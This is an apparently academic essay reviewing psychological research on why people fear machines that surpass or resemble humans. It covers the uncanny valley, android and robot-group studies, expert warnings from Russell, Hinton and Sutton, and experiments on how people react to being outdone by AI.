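Most modern warnings compare humans with some animal that humans have outdone, and the choice of animal matters a lot. Envisioning, a technology site, credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with popularizing the "gorilla problem". According to Campanella (2024), the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise by chance to the human lineage about ten million years ago. The two species still share almost 98% of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. Gorillas now have almost no say in what happens to them. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy among much more intelligent machines. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on the book, he argues against colleagues who dismiss the danger.

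Supremacy and autonomy are different things. The gorillas lost both, but the people in Turing's talk have lost only their supremacy.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to today's AI, told *60 Minutes* that he expected AI to make humans the second most intelligent beings on the planet (Hogg, 2023, *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*). He later told the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ (2025) that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the "apex intelligence" should "ask a chicken".

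The joke depends on what people do to chickens. A chicken's troubles are the cage and the slaughterhouse, and as far as anyone knows it isn't ashamed of being less clever than the farmer. Gorillas suffer from hunters and shrinking forests. Both comparisons use the language of rank to warn of a realistic threat. Butler chose the dog and the horse and arrived at a much more pleasant forecast, though he conceded that machines would depend on us only until they could reproduce without our help. (The robots of *R.U.R.* couldn't, and killed nearly everyone anyway.)

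Hinton also talks about pride. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that at a New York conference in May 2026 he predicted that creating a new type of being would be the third great humiliation, after Copernicus and Darwin (he leaves out Freud). Hinton said that people were reacting as they did to the first two, by insisting that there is "something really special about people". He agrees that people are special to other people, but he doesn't think we have anything that AI won't eventually get.

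The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that the people who build language models are creating "interactive fiction" rather than beings, and that this fiction is trained to predict the language of actual beings. His argument is about how the models work, so whether it is right doesn't depend on how he feels about sharing the planet. It also leaves most of the question about rank open, since a program doesn't have to be a being to outdo people.

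*Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, an online commentary on one of his interviews, makes a distinction between humbling people and endangering them that Hinton's list obscures. Copernicus and Darwin only humbled them. Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%, and anyone who believes that figure has reason enough to be afraid. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* recounts a similar fear from 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that war machines following the rules of a game might win a nominal victory that humanity would not survive.

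### Proud parents

Some people would welcome being surpassed. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, called future robots our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name, and later wrote that we should give them every advantage and bow out when we can no longer contribute.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from trial and reward, thinks a succession from humans to machines is inevitable. He gave four reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He said we can choose whether to regard the machines as our offspring and be proud of them, or regard them as alien and be horrified.

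Sutton's premises at best give reasons to expect a succession, not to want one. But his remark about choice fits social identity theory well. If people count the machines as part of their own group, the machines' success raises the group's standing and nobody is outranked. A researcher could test this by describing the same superior machine to some people as humanity's child and to others as humanity's rival.

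The comparison with parents is weaker than it looks. Parents who are glad when a daughter outdoes them usually expect her to let them live and to carry on something they care about. If the machines felt nothing, it's hard to see what they would be carrying on for us. Butler called his machines "glorious creatures" with no jealousy, regrets or wants, but that could describe either a conscious being free of those feelings or a machine that feels nothing at all.

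### Who has the most to lose?

In a 2017 essay in *Aeon*, the philosopher Stephen Cave traced the fear to a long Western tradition of using intelligence to decide who may rule. Plato wanted philosophers in charge, and Aristotle held that some people are slaves by nature because they lack the full power of reason. Europeans later justified their colonies in similar terms, and in the twentieth century officials used intelligence tests to decide whom to sterilize. Anyone who believes that the more intelligent have a right to rule must worry about a more intelligent machine. Cave concluded that those who have gained most from this belief, mainly white Western men, have the most to fear from it.

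This explanation is more testable than Freud's theory because it predicts who should be most afraid. But the history could also support the opposite prediction. People whose ancestors lived under rulers who claimed to be cleverer know what that rule was like, and might fear a repeat more than the rulers' descendants do. Cave's evidence is also about how elites justified their power, so it doesn't show what people think when they imagine a robot army.

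Rekveld doubts that humans are supreme on earth. He may be right, but people only need to believe they are supreme to feel anxious about being surpassed.

### From pride to fear of revolt

Butler's professor cares about humanity's rank, expects to be miserable without it, and wants to destroy the machines for that reason. Any one of these could be false of people in general, even if the others are true.

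A researcher could test whether people care about humanity's rank by seeing what they would give up to keep it. The test, modelled on the minimal group experiments, might offer a choice between a future in which machines cure many diseases and surpass human scientists, and one in which fewer diseases are cured but humans remain the best scientists. Participants would have to believe that the machines were safe and that nobody would lose an income. If hardly anyone chose the second future, that would count against the status hypothesis.

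People can care about a rank and still get over losing it, as football supporters do after relegation. But Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, retired in 2019, three years after losing to the program AlphaGo, and said that even the top player now faced an opponent nobody could beat. Other people still play Go, though, and most of them never had a title to lose. Short experiments can show that being outperformed hurts, but not whether the hurt lasts. Finding that out would require following people for years to see whether their wellbeing or motivation drops once they accept that machines outdo humans, apart from any effect on their wages.

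The link between pride and fear of revolt needs the most evidence. An experimenter could describe Turing's machine with an off switch to people and test whether learning of its superiority made them more likely to expect an uprising. A survey that found pride and fear in the same people wouldn't be enough, because people may resent the machines' cleverness because they already expect an attack.

Pride may also make some people less afraid. Turing thought that pride leads people to deny that machines could ever think, and anyone who denies that has little reason to fear a revolt by thinking machines. A survey could therefore miss a link between pride and fear, because pride might frighten some people and reassure others. Researchers would need to ask separately whether people expect machines to surpass humans, then look for the link among those who do.

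## Why do human-looking robots, and robots in groups, seem threatening?

A robot that looks too human can unsettle people even in a photograph, before they know what it can do. This unease differs from wounded pride, which requires a machine that does something better than people do. Several robots together may also unsettle people in a way that one robot doesn't. An army of androids would combine the two effects, though researchers have mostly studied them separately.

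### The uncanny valley

In 1970 Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, published a short essay in an obscure Japanese journal about how people would respond to robots that looked almost human. It attracted almost no attention for years. Kageki (2012), in *An Uncanny Mind*, traces the English name for his idea, "the uncanny valley," to a 1978 book by Jasia Reichardt.

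*The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), the authorised English version of the essay, describes a graph of how much affinity people feel for something against how human it looks. An industrial robot arm is near zero on both. A toy robot with a face and limbs is higher on both, since it looks more human and children grow attached to it. Mori thought affinity rises with human likeness until the thing is almost human, then plunges below zero into the uncanny valley, and recovers only when the likeness is more or less complete.

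Mori's main example is a prosthetic hand with wrinkles, veins and fingerprints. It looks real at a glance, but someone who shakes it feels a cold, boneless grip and finds it eerie. Movement makes this worse. One robot at the 1970 world exposition in Osaka had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face so that it could smile, and at half speed the smile turned creepy. Mori also briefly imagined a craftsman who wakes in the night and is looking for something among a crowd of mannequins in his workshop when they start to move.

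Mori offered no measurements. He suggested that a healthy person who dies falls from the top of the graph into the valley, and that the eerie feeling is part of our instinct for self-preservation, though he admitted he hadn't thought about the question deeply. In a footnote he added that the instinct probably protects us from dangers we can get close to, such as corpses and other species, and not from distant ones such as floods. If he was right, the valley would explain why someone steps back from an android, but not obviously why they would expect a revolt, which is more like a distant danger.

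The idea of the uncanny valley became far more popular than its evidence justified. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, in *No Place for Robots*, criticizes people for treating it almost as a law of nature. Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015), in *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, were surprised at how inconsistent the findings were. Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, are more confident, and report that over two-thirds of the relevant studies found the effect. *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience* (2025), which pooled studies of computer avatars, found that moderately realistic avatars were eerier than crude or highly realistic ones. This roughly matches the curve Mori drew, although avatars aren't robots. The effect is probably real, at least for some kinds of almost-human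 figure.

### Why almost human is eerie

One of many explanations is that people can't decide what a human-looking robot is. Yamada, Kawabe and Ihaya (2012), in *Categorization difficulty is associated with negative evaluation in the “uncanny valley” phenomenon*, found that difficulty categorizing something was associated with judging it more negatively. But *Persistence of the uncanny valley* (2015) cites experiments in which ambiguous faces near the human end of the scale produced pleasant feelings. The explanation also doesn't account for skeletons, which are eerie even though everybody knows what they are.

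Another explanation is that the parts don't match, as when a robot's head has a human voice. Kätsyri and colleagues found support for this as one cause of the uncanny valley. A third is that the eerie feeling may have evolved to keep people away from infection. *The uncanny valley effect and immune activation in virtual reality* (2025) describes indirect evidence for this, mainly that people treat harmless birthmarks and acne as if they were contagious. A fourth proposal is that people see a face as a whole pattern, with the eyes and mouth a certain distance apart, and small errors in that pattern stand out more when the face is more realistic.

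Diel and MacDorman compared nine families of theory in one experiment. They showed 136 people ten kinds of picture, including faces, cats and houses with some features turned upside down, and asked how eerie and cold each one seemed. The face-pattern theory correctly predicted eight of the nine effects they found, as did a theory that unusual features are eerie, and eerier on something that looks human. Threat avoidance, which includes the infection theory, predicted seven, and uncertainty about categories predicted only three. They warn that these scores depend partly on which predictions they chose to test.

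The theories may be compatible. In *Understanding the Uncanny* (2017), odd features and ambiguity both made people rate a figure as eerier and break off the encounter sooner. People were most averse to robots with a very human head on a mechanical body and to real people wearing black contact lenses that covered the whole eye. Researchers still disagree about whether the feeling starts with conflicting signals from the senses or with higher-level thought, according to *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* (2025).

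If the feeling starts in the senses, it has little to do with robots as such. A badly drawn face would produce it too, without any fear of a takeover. The theory most relevant to a robot uprising is that human-looking machines threaten human identity. Diel and MacDorman left it out of their comparison, but other psychologists had already tested it.

### Impostors

Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, in *Blurring human-machine distinctions* (2016), started from the idea of a distinctiveness threat, which implies that people would dislike a machine that could pass for human. They compared androids to impostors, people who claim to belong to a group when they don't. Groups tend to treat discovered impostors harshly. In one earlier study, gay participants judged that a straight man who claimed to be gay blurred the boundary between the groups. An android could similarly blur the boundary between humans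 and machines, even though it doesn't choose to deceive anyone.

On Mori's graph, an android indistinguishable from a human is past the uncanny valley, so people would feel at ease with it. The distinctiveness theory instead predicts that it would be the most threatening machine of all, provided people know that such machines exist.

In Study 1, 182 Italians contacted through email and Facebook each looked at two photographs of one robot. Some saw a mechanical robot, such as a snake-like machine or a four-legged explorer, and others saw a humanoid or an android. They then rated four statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral. The statements were that the robot seemed to lessen the value of human existence, could damage relations between people, could easily be used for evil, and would soon control humans. The average of the four ratings was the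 robot's "damage" score.

Study 2 used 51 psychology students at the University of Trento, 49 of them women. Each student rated all three types of robot, and also rated how much each type blurred the line between humans and machines.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Mechanical | Humanoid | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: looks human | 1.22 | 2.15 | 4.91 |
| Study 1: damage to humans | 2.19 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
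| Study 2: looks human | 1.07 | 2.03 | 5.97 |
| Study 2: blurs the human-machine line | 1.73 | 2.72 | 4.47 |
| Study 2: damage to humans | 2.78 | 3.08 | 4.16 |

Androids had the highest damage scores in both studies. In Study 1, they scored about three-quarters of a standard deviation above mechanical robots, which is a fairly large gap, while the gap between humanoids and mechanical robots was small enough to be chance. The type of robot accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in scores in Study 1 (a partial eta squared of 0.09) and 57% in Study 2. These percentages aren't comparable because each person in Study 2 rated every robot, so the analysis could remove differences in how high or low people tend to score overall, which makes the effect look much bigger.

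The averages are also rather low. A score of 3.23 is on the "disagree" side of neutral, so the typical person in Study 1 didn't think even the android would do the damage described. In Study 2, the android's score was barely above neutral. Participants found androids more worrying than other robots, but they weren't necessarily afraid of them.

### Looks or minds?

In Study 1, Ferrari and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which tests whether a third measure can account statistically for the link between two others. Once they allowed for how human each robot looked, its type no longer predicted the damage score. They also tested whether people might fear androids because they think androids are more likely to have a mind, but ratings of how far the robot could feel things like fear and pain didn't account for the link between type and damage score.

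This is decent evidence that looks matter by themselves, but weaker evidence that minds don't. Participants rated androids' capacity to feel at an average of only 2.39 out of 7, presumably because a photograph gives no reason to think that a robot feels anything. People might react differently to a robot they really believed to be conscious, and testing that would take a separate experiment. The measure of looks also has a problem, because one of its three statements was "I think the robot looks too much like a human". Agreeing with that statement expresses disapproval as well as a judgment about appearance, which would inflate the link between looks and damage.

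In Study 2, the blurred line between humans and machines accounted for only part of the androids' higher damage score. Eeriness could account for some of the rest.

The damage score also combines different fears, including fear of the people who own the robot ("could easily be used for evil") and fear of the robot itself ("will soon control humans"). Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge this and report a similar pattern for each statement. If so, people who saw an android were somewhat more likely to expect a takeover, based only on its appearance. The pattern may also mean that they had a vague bad feeling about the android and agreed a little more with anything negative.

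In their paper *I, Robot*, Müller, Gao and colleagues (2021) repeated the test three times, with 55, 60 and 67 participants. In all three studies, the blurring of the line between humans and machines accounted for the link between the type of robot and the damage people expected. The third study used new pictures, so the result doesn't depend on a few especially creepy androids. The results for minds were inconsistent. People who credited robots with more ability to think and plan also expected more damage from them, but this held only for mechanical robots in the second study and only for androids in the third. Müller and colleagues suggest that participants may have found it hard to imagine that a robot in a picture had a mind.

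Most participants in these three studies, and nearly all in Ferrari's second study, were women of about 19. In Study 1, which had equal numbers of men and women, the women were more concerned about robots than the men were (2.91 against 2.44). Mostly female samples may therefore overstate the general level of worry, but that wouldn't explain why androids got the worst ratings.

The use of photographs is a more serious limitation, because people may feel differently about a robot they have met. Ferrari and colleagues cite a study in which visitors talked to the android Geminoid HI-1, and 45 of their 70 comments included something positive. Mori would have predicted the opposite, since he thought movement makes the uncanny valley deeper. Perhaps the visitors enjoyed the novelty or were being polite.

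### The Japanese comments

The statements used for the damage score came from Japanese research that began with people's own comments, which makes it less likely that researchers put the fears into people's heads by asking about them. In *Development of a psychological scale for general impressions of humanoid*, Kamide, Kawabe and colleagues (2013) asked 919 Japanese people to write down whatever they felt about 11 robots. They turned the comments into a questionnaire, which 2,624 more people used to rate the robots. The answers fell into nine groups, one of which the team named "Repulsion". According to Ferrari and colleagues' summary, many of the comments expressed a fear that people would use the robots for evil, or that the robots would threaten human relations, human identity and humanity in general.

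So some people raise these worries without prompting, even in Japan, which has a reputation for liking robots. Like the Italians, the Japanese participants thought androids were more of a threat than humanoids. In *Relationship between familiarity and humanness of robots*, Kamide's team reports that rounded robots seemed more familiar than mechanical-looking ones, even though they seemed less human. A designer can apparently make a robot more appealing without making it more like a person, as Mori advised. He recommended stopping at the first hill, and pointed out that glasses can be charming even though they look nothing like eyes.

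### Does any of this concern rank?

The androids in the photographs did nothing clever, so the reaction to them gives little direct support to the status hypothesis.

Ferrari and colleagues collected some evidence on whether people fear androids because they prize humanity's position. Before the students in Study 2 saw any robots, they completed a questionnaire about how highly they regarded humanity. If the status hypothesis were right, those with the highest regard should have reacted most strongly, but a footnote reports that they didn't. This result isn't conclusive, because the study had only 51 students and thinking well of humanity isn't quite the same as wanting it to be on top. Yogeeswaran and colleagues offer a more direct test, because they varied a robot's looks and its abilities together.

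### From one robot to many

Psychologists use the word *entitativity* for how much a set of individuals seems to be a single unit. People rate families and sports teams high on it, and bus queues low. Donald Campbell coined the word in the 1950s, drawing on research into how people see shapes. Objects that are close together, look alike or move in the same direction appear to belong together, and he thought the same was true of people. Shared goals and frequent contact also make people seem more like a unit.

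People can be more hostile to a close-knit group of humans than to a loose one. Fraune, Nishiwaki and colleagues (2017), in *Threatening Flocks and Mindful Snowflakes*, tested whether this is also true of robots. Participants in the United States and Japan responded to single robots, a varied group or a uniform, cohesive group. They viewed the cohesive groups more negatively than single robots and found them more threatening than the varied groups. They also thought the varied groups had more of a mind than single robots did, and were more willing to interact with the varied groups.

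Other papers, such as *You Had Me at Hello* by Bejarano, Reig and colleagues, sometimes report this last finding as a general preference for groups over single robots, but Fraune and colleagues report it only for varied groups. If it were true of all groups, people would seem to both welcome and fear robots in numbers. The narrower result is easier to understand. Numbers alone don't seem to frighten people, and may even attract them, but uniformity puts them off.

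The results were similar in the United States and Japan, although earlier research had suggested that Americans and Japanese respond differently to cohesive groups.

If these results are right, the robots of different colours and languages that Domin plans in *R.U.R.* would have frightened his customers less than the old ones, and might also have seemed to them to have more of a mind. The experiment fits poorly with the idea that people fear machines more when they see more mind in them, because people wanted to meet the groups that seemed to have more of a mind.

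People's dislike of uniform groups of robots has at least two possible explanations. They may be applying a habit learned from human groups, in which matching clothes and movements often mean soldiers, police or a rival team's supporters. Or they may reason that coordinated machines could do more harm than machines that get in each other's way. The second explanation is a sensible concern about physical danger and doesn't require any threat to people's identity or pride.

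### When varied groups are worse

The findings are mixed. Researchers at City University of Hong Kong showed people videos in which groups of robots socially rejected a human. Rejection by the less cohesive groups felt worse and caused more anxiety than rejection by the more cohesive ones. The university's summary gives no figures, so the difference could be small.

This doesn't have to contradict Fraune and colleagues, because feeling rejected isn't the same as feeling threatened. If five identical robots turn away from you, you can blame a single faulty program, but five different robots seem more like they have each formed their own opinion of you. This explanation is only a guess, but it fits the finding that varied robots seem to have more mind, since a snub hurts more from something that appears to have thought about it.

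Cohesion can even be an advantage. Bejarano and colleagues cite research in which people cooperating with robots viewed them more positively, and were more willing to interact with them, when the robots seemed more cohesive. It probably matters whose side the robots are on, since a cohesive group makes a better ally but a tougher opponent.

People seem willing to have robots on their side. In an experiment by Friederike Eyssel and Dieta Kuchenbrandt, Germans rated a robot more favourably when they believed it came from Germany rather than Turkey. *Our Robots, Our Team* (Fraune, 2020) describes earlier findings that people favour robots on their own team over outsiders, though they favour human teammates more. So people can see humans and machines as opposing sides, but they don't do so automatically. The governments in Čapek's play weren't afraid of uniform ranks of robots while they commanded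 them.

### One mind or many

A robot army could be many machines that have agreed on something, or one machine with many bodies. Bejarano and colleagues studied which of the two people perceive when they see a group of robots. They showed 166 people short animations of three robots introducing themselves at a help desk, with each person watching seven of the 42 versions. The robots all spoke at once, took turns, or let one do the talking. They said "I am" or "we are", and had separate names and voices or shared ones.

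People then described who they thought they were dealing with. Of 1,112 responses about three robots behind a desk, 586 implied a single mind for all the bodies and 542 implied a separate mind for each. Some implied both, usually when one robot spoke for the other two.

A single mind controlling a thousand bodies doesn't fit the uprising scenario, in which separate machines band together. Skynet in *The Terminator* is a single mind of this kind, while the robots of *R.U.R.* are individuals who use a manifesto to organize. The two armies might look identical from the outside, but they would call for different precautions. With a shared mind, people might fear that a single fault will spread to every machine at once. With separate minds, they might fear that the machines will talk to each other and agree to revolt.

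Some people dislike the idea of one mind controlling several robots. Bejarano and colleagues cite studies in which some users felt uncomfortable when robots' minds and bodies didn't pair one to one, as a human's do, even when the arrangement made the robots more efficient.

### How much of the army does this explain?

The soldiers in fictional robot armies look alike, move in step and share a goal, which is almost everything that makes a group look like a unit. Fraune and colleagues offer a reason rows of identical robots look more sinister than a mix of different ones, and Ferrari and colleagues offer a reason they look worse with human faces. Ferrari's team varied the robots' looks and Fraune's varied their grouping, so neither experiment shows whether the two effects add up, as Mori assumed with his mannequins. They might not, because an android that can pass for a person has to look like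 an individual, and people would recognize a row of fifty identical androids as robots.

Neither effect explains why people expect a revolt. The robots in these experiments hadn't disobeyed anyone, and at most they made people somewhat more inclined to think badly of robots. People who already believe that machines will rebel may find a revolt easier to picture when they see rows of robots with identical faces.

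It is also unclear how the findings apply to groups of AI agents without bodies. They can't look eerie or march, but they can share a name, a voice and a way of talking, which are among the cues that Bejarano and colleagues varied. Copies of one program could easily be more uniform than any group of robots. If uniformity is what bothers people, giving each copy its own name and manner should make the group seem less threatening, even though the copies could act together just as well as before.

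## What happens when people learn that machines outdo them?

The androids in Ferrari's photographs only had to look human, but to test evolutionary-status anxiety, an experimenter has to tell people that a machine is better than they are and see whether that bothers them. Several teams have tried this with films, rigged puzzles and advertising claims. Being outdone does seem to bother people, but it doesn't reliably make them fear or avoid the machine.

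### The android that plays better tennis

For their main experiment, Yogeeswaran and colleagues recruited 331 Americans online to watch a four-minute film that looked like a documentary. They excluded 20 who didn't finish, or who finished too quickly to have watched the film, which left 311. In the film, a narrator described recent advances over real footage of robots cleaning, driving and looking after old people. It also included a one-minute interview with either the android Geminoid HI-2 or the humanoid robot NAO. Both spoke with the same recorded voice.

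In one version, the robot and the narrator told viewers that the new generation of robots could outperform humans at physical tasks such as weight-lifting and tennis and at mental tasks such as chess and problem-solving. In the other, they said only that the robots could do these tasks. Viewers then rated how threatening they found robots in general, and how much they supported a US government robotics programme and public spending on robotics research.

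| Average rating | Android, outperforms humans | Android, no comparison | Humanoid, outperforms humans | Humanoid, no comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic threat (1 to 7) | 4.88 | 4.33 | 4.25 | 4.49 |
| Identity threat (1 to 7) | 4.56 | 3.87 | 3.65 | 3.74 |
| Support for robotics research (1 to 10) | 5.12 | 5.94 | 5.85 | 5.21 |

The claim of superiority raised both kinds of threat, but only for the android. People who heard it scored 0.55 points higher on realistic threat and 0.69 points higher on identity threat than people who saw the same android without the comparison. Each is a modest gap of about 0.4 of a standard deviation. For NAO, the same claim made no reliable difference, and both averages fell slightly. The android's looks had little effect by themselves, since people found the two robots about equally threatening when nobody compared them with humans.

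Support for research fell from 5.94 to 5.12 when the android outperformed humans. It rose when the NAO robot did, although the rise could be due to chance. Perhaps taxpayers who see NAO as only a machine would rather fund one that performs well.

Yogeeswaran's team had expected the claim of superiority to matter whatever the robot looked like, but it mattered only for the android. This is awkward for the status hypothesis, because the humanoid's makers claimed the same superiority over humans. The team suggests that people see a capable humanoid as a useful device and assume that humans control it, as Domin does in *R.U.R.*, whereas with an android that outdoes people, neither looks nor ability would set humans apart. If so, a narrower version of the hypothesis could still hold, in which people mind being surpassed only by something they would compare themselves with.

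Fear of physical harm explains the result nearly as well. An android that is stronger and smarter than people and can pass for one of them would be a very dangerous enemy, as the team also mentions. Viewers heard about strength and intelligence together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Support for robotics research was also more strongly correlated with realistic threat (−0.45) than with identity threat (−0.30). People who opposed the research seem to have been thinking more about jobs and safety than about human uniqueness.

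The combination of looks and ability accounted for only about 2% of the variation in each of the three ratings. The experiment also used just one android and one humanoid, and NAO may seem friendlier. Viewers of the main film may also have doubted that NAO could beat a person at tennis. People in the pilot study rated the two robots about equally able to do the tasks, with averages between 5.66 and 6.04 out of 7, but they had been told only that the robots could do them.

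### A better colleague

A film about robots in general prompts people to react on behalf of humanity. *Head and Heart*, Grundke's (2023) doctoral thesis in psychology, looks instead at what happens when a machine outdoes someone personally at work. Grundke had reason to expect trouble, because research on human colleagues had found that employees sometimes sabotage a co-worker who threatens their standing.

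In her first experiment, 104 people worked with a NAO robot over a video call on 40 verbal tasks from an intelligence test, in five rounds of eight. Grundke told them that the tasks needed some creativity and that anyone who contributed more than the robot would get an extra reward. She gave them fake feedback, telling some that they had supplied 80% of the solutions and others that the robot had. She then repeated the experiment online with 589 people and a simulated AI without a body.

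Grundke predicted that people who came second would feel their status was threatened, and would therefore be less willing to work with the machine. They did feel threatened in both experiments, but those who felt it more strongly were *more* willing to work with the machine. The best predictor of willingness was how useful people thought the machine was, which also helped explain why they felt threatened.

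Being outdone hurt the pride of Grundke's participants, but if anything they felt more warmly toward the machine, not the dislike or fear that a simple account would predict. It's unlikely that they enjoyed feeling threatened. The machine's usefulness probably produced both reactions, since a partner who solves four-fifths of the puzzles is both humbling and good to have, and the benefit probably outweighed the hurt.

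This doesn't refute the status hypothesis, because someone can be glad to work with an AI and still dread what AI will do to humanity's position. Grundke also didn't give anyone a human partner who did 80% of the work, so we can't tell whether being outdone by a machine hurts more than being outdone by a person.

In another project in the thesis, with samples of 335 and 536, people found a robot that could apparently read thoughts eerier than one that read emotions. People can read emotions themselves but not thoughts, so the eerier robot was the one with a superhuman ability. Their reaction might be status anxiety, though most people would also like to keep their thoughts private.

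The other project used videos in which a person pushed a robot around with a hockey stick. Viewers disliked the robot for seeming incompetent when it couldn't keep hold of a box, even though the person with the stick had caused its failures. Grundke and her co-authors had expected them to dislike it for seeming to have a mind. If people mainly wanted machines to stay below them, the robot's apparent incompetence should have reassured them.

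### Losing, and refusing to lose

*Being Human in the Age of Superhuman AI*, a summary of the research by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes another experiment, in which people played a visual reasoning game against what they believed was an AI. Afterwards, the researchers showed them made-up times indicating that they had either won or lost.

The losers had a weaker sense of agency, the feeling that they could control what happened through their own actions (averaging 4.06, against 5.00 for the winners). They were also less confident about that kind of task (3.30 against 3.63). Their general self-confidence didn't suffer, and they were hardly more anxious about AI than the winners were (2.40 against 2.34, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

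According to OwnYourAI, losing still raised anxiety indirectly, because people who felt less capable and less in control were more anxious about AI. The researchers didn't manipulate those feelings separately, so it's also possible that people who were already nervous about AI were quicker to feel helpless when it beat them. Nobody in the experiment lost to a human, so part of the drop in confidence may have come from losing at all, rather than from losing to AI.

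People can also avoid feeling defeated by refusing to believe the machine is any good. In research covered by Kellogg Insight, which Northwestern University's business school publishes, people who thought a writer was an AI rated the writer's sense of humour about 16% lower and were about 15% more confident that they could write a better joke. In a parallel study, people who believed an AI had made a work of art became more confident in their own drawing. The same happened with a captioned cartoon, a short story and even a highly praised poem.

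This makes it harder to test the status hypothesis with a machine that writes better poems than any living poet. People might read a superb poem, learn that a machine wrote it, and decide that they could do better, in which case they can't feel outranked by it.

After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, professional Go players found it much harder to deny that machines could outplay them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) covers more than 5.8 million decisions that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, rated by a superhuman program. Lee's retirement is better known, but professionals as a group kept playing, and their decisions improved significantly after AI surpassed them. We can't tell from their moves how they felt, since a player can be miserable and still learn from the machine.

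### "Better than human" as a slogan

Some companies advertise their machines as better than humans. The start-up Artisan AI promoted its AI worker, Ava, with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". The American Marketing Association's *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as "Better than Humans"* describes four experiments on this kind of marketing. Claims that AI was better than humans made some people see AI as a threat to humanity, think less of the brand and become more inclined to boycott it.

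Only people who were already very anxious about AI reacted this way, while calmer people were neutral. People can be very anxious about AI for reasons unrelated to human superiority, such as their jobs, so this result doesn't quite match what the status hypothesis predicts.

"Threat to humanity" is also ambiguous, because it could mean extinction or a loss of dignity. The American Marketing Association refers both to "existential fears about human identity" and to reminders of AI dominance. Someone who expected machines to kill everyone might give the same answer as someone who merely felt belittled.

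The researchers also tried reassuring people by telling them that the AI, though superior, wasn't conscious and was better only at particular tasks. People then felt less threatened. The machine was still better than they were at its job, so its superiority can't have been the whole problem. But the message made two points at once, so we can't tell which calmed people. A supporter of the status hypothesis could reply that a machine with one talent lowers humanity's rank much less than a machine that is better at everything.

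More direct support may come from *Defending Human Identity*, a poster at a psychology convention in Barcelona. Wang (2026) reports ten studies of "zero-sum" beliefs, in which any gain for humans or AI is a loss for the other. These beliefs made people see AI as a greater threat to human identity and turn against it. People defended themselves by denying that AI was competent and refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when the AI was superior and when humans and AI shared the task, but weaker when the task was dangerous.

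If those findings hold up, being surpassed mainly bothers people who think they are in a contest, which is close to what Tajfel and Turner would predict. The denial of competence would also fit the low opinion people had of AI's jokes. But Wang's account is only a two-sentence abstract with no figures, so it is weak evidence for now.

### What people decide is human

Psychologists in the tradition of Tajfel and Turner call it *social creativity* when a group that does badly in one comparison looks for another, or decides that the first one never mattered much. For example, a school that always loses at football may come to pride itself on its choir.

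Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford, suspected that people do this with AI. They had noticed that people discussing AlphaGo's victories often sounded defensive and soon turned to what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they tested the idea. They listed 20 human attributes, ten they thought humans share with AI (such as using logic, communicating and doing computations) and ten they thought distinctively human (such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love).

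About 800 people then read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable traits of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes. Santoro and Monin called this the "AI effect", and got the same result when they just told people that AI was improving. They had also expected people to give lower ratings to the shared attributes, such as logic, but that didn't happen.

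*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* reports almost the reverse. Its three experiments, with 920 Chinese participants in total, were about agency, here meaning the capacity to think and act. In the first, with 240 people, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. Another read that robots still had very little, with the Roomba as an example, and a third read nothing. Everyone then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

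The group that read about impressive robots averaged 4.65, compared with 5.20 for the group that read about limited ones and 5.01 for those who read nothing. So the first group downgraded the abilities that machines seemed to have acquired.

The second experiment, with 350 people, suggested why. Reading about impressive robots raised distinctiveness threat from 4.09 to 5.10 out of 7, and this accounted for part of the drop in how essential agency seemed to being human. In the third, 330 people read either that robots' behaviour is enough to show human-like agency or that it isn't, because the underlying mechanisms differ. The first text made agency seem slightly less essential to being human. Neither experiment changed people's view of how essential feelings and desires are.

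Santoro and Monin found that people come to see the traits machines lack as more human, while the Chinese experiments found that they come to see the traits machines share as less human. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* attributes this difference to the experiments' materials. Santoro and Monin's shared attributes included abilities such as detecting sounds, which nobody had thought of as especially human. Everyone in the second Chinese experiment read about a robot, so feelings may already have seemed so human that their ratings could not rise further. That explains part of the difference, but Santoro and Monin's shared list also included using language and communicating, which people surely did think of as human.

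The wording of the Chinese scale may explain more. Participants rated whether an ability was more essential for humans or for robots. Someone who has just read that robots plan and communicate well might rate planning closer to the robot end because it now seems important for robots, without becoming less sure that it is important for humans or reacting defensively. Santoro and Monin avoided this problem by asking what is essential to being human. But their result may not reflect anxiety either, since reading about any non-human thing that reasons may draw attention to the differences that remain.

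If people redefine humanity this way, they may feel the loss of rank only briefly. Once someone decides that love and humour are what count, a machine that wins at Go is no longer a rival. Social creativity could therefore relieve status anxiety, or only keep it from showing up in polls. This strategy would work less well if machines also came to seem moral, funny or loving, and *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* warns that people might then become hostile.

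### Firmer ranks and colder hearts

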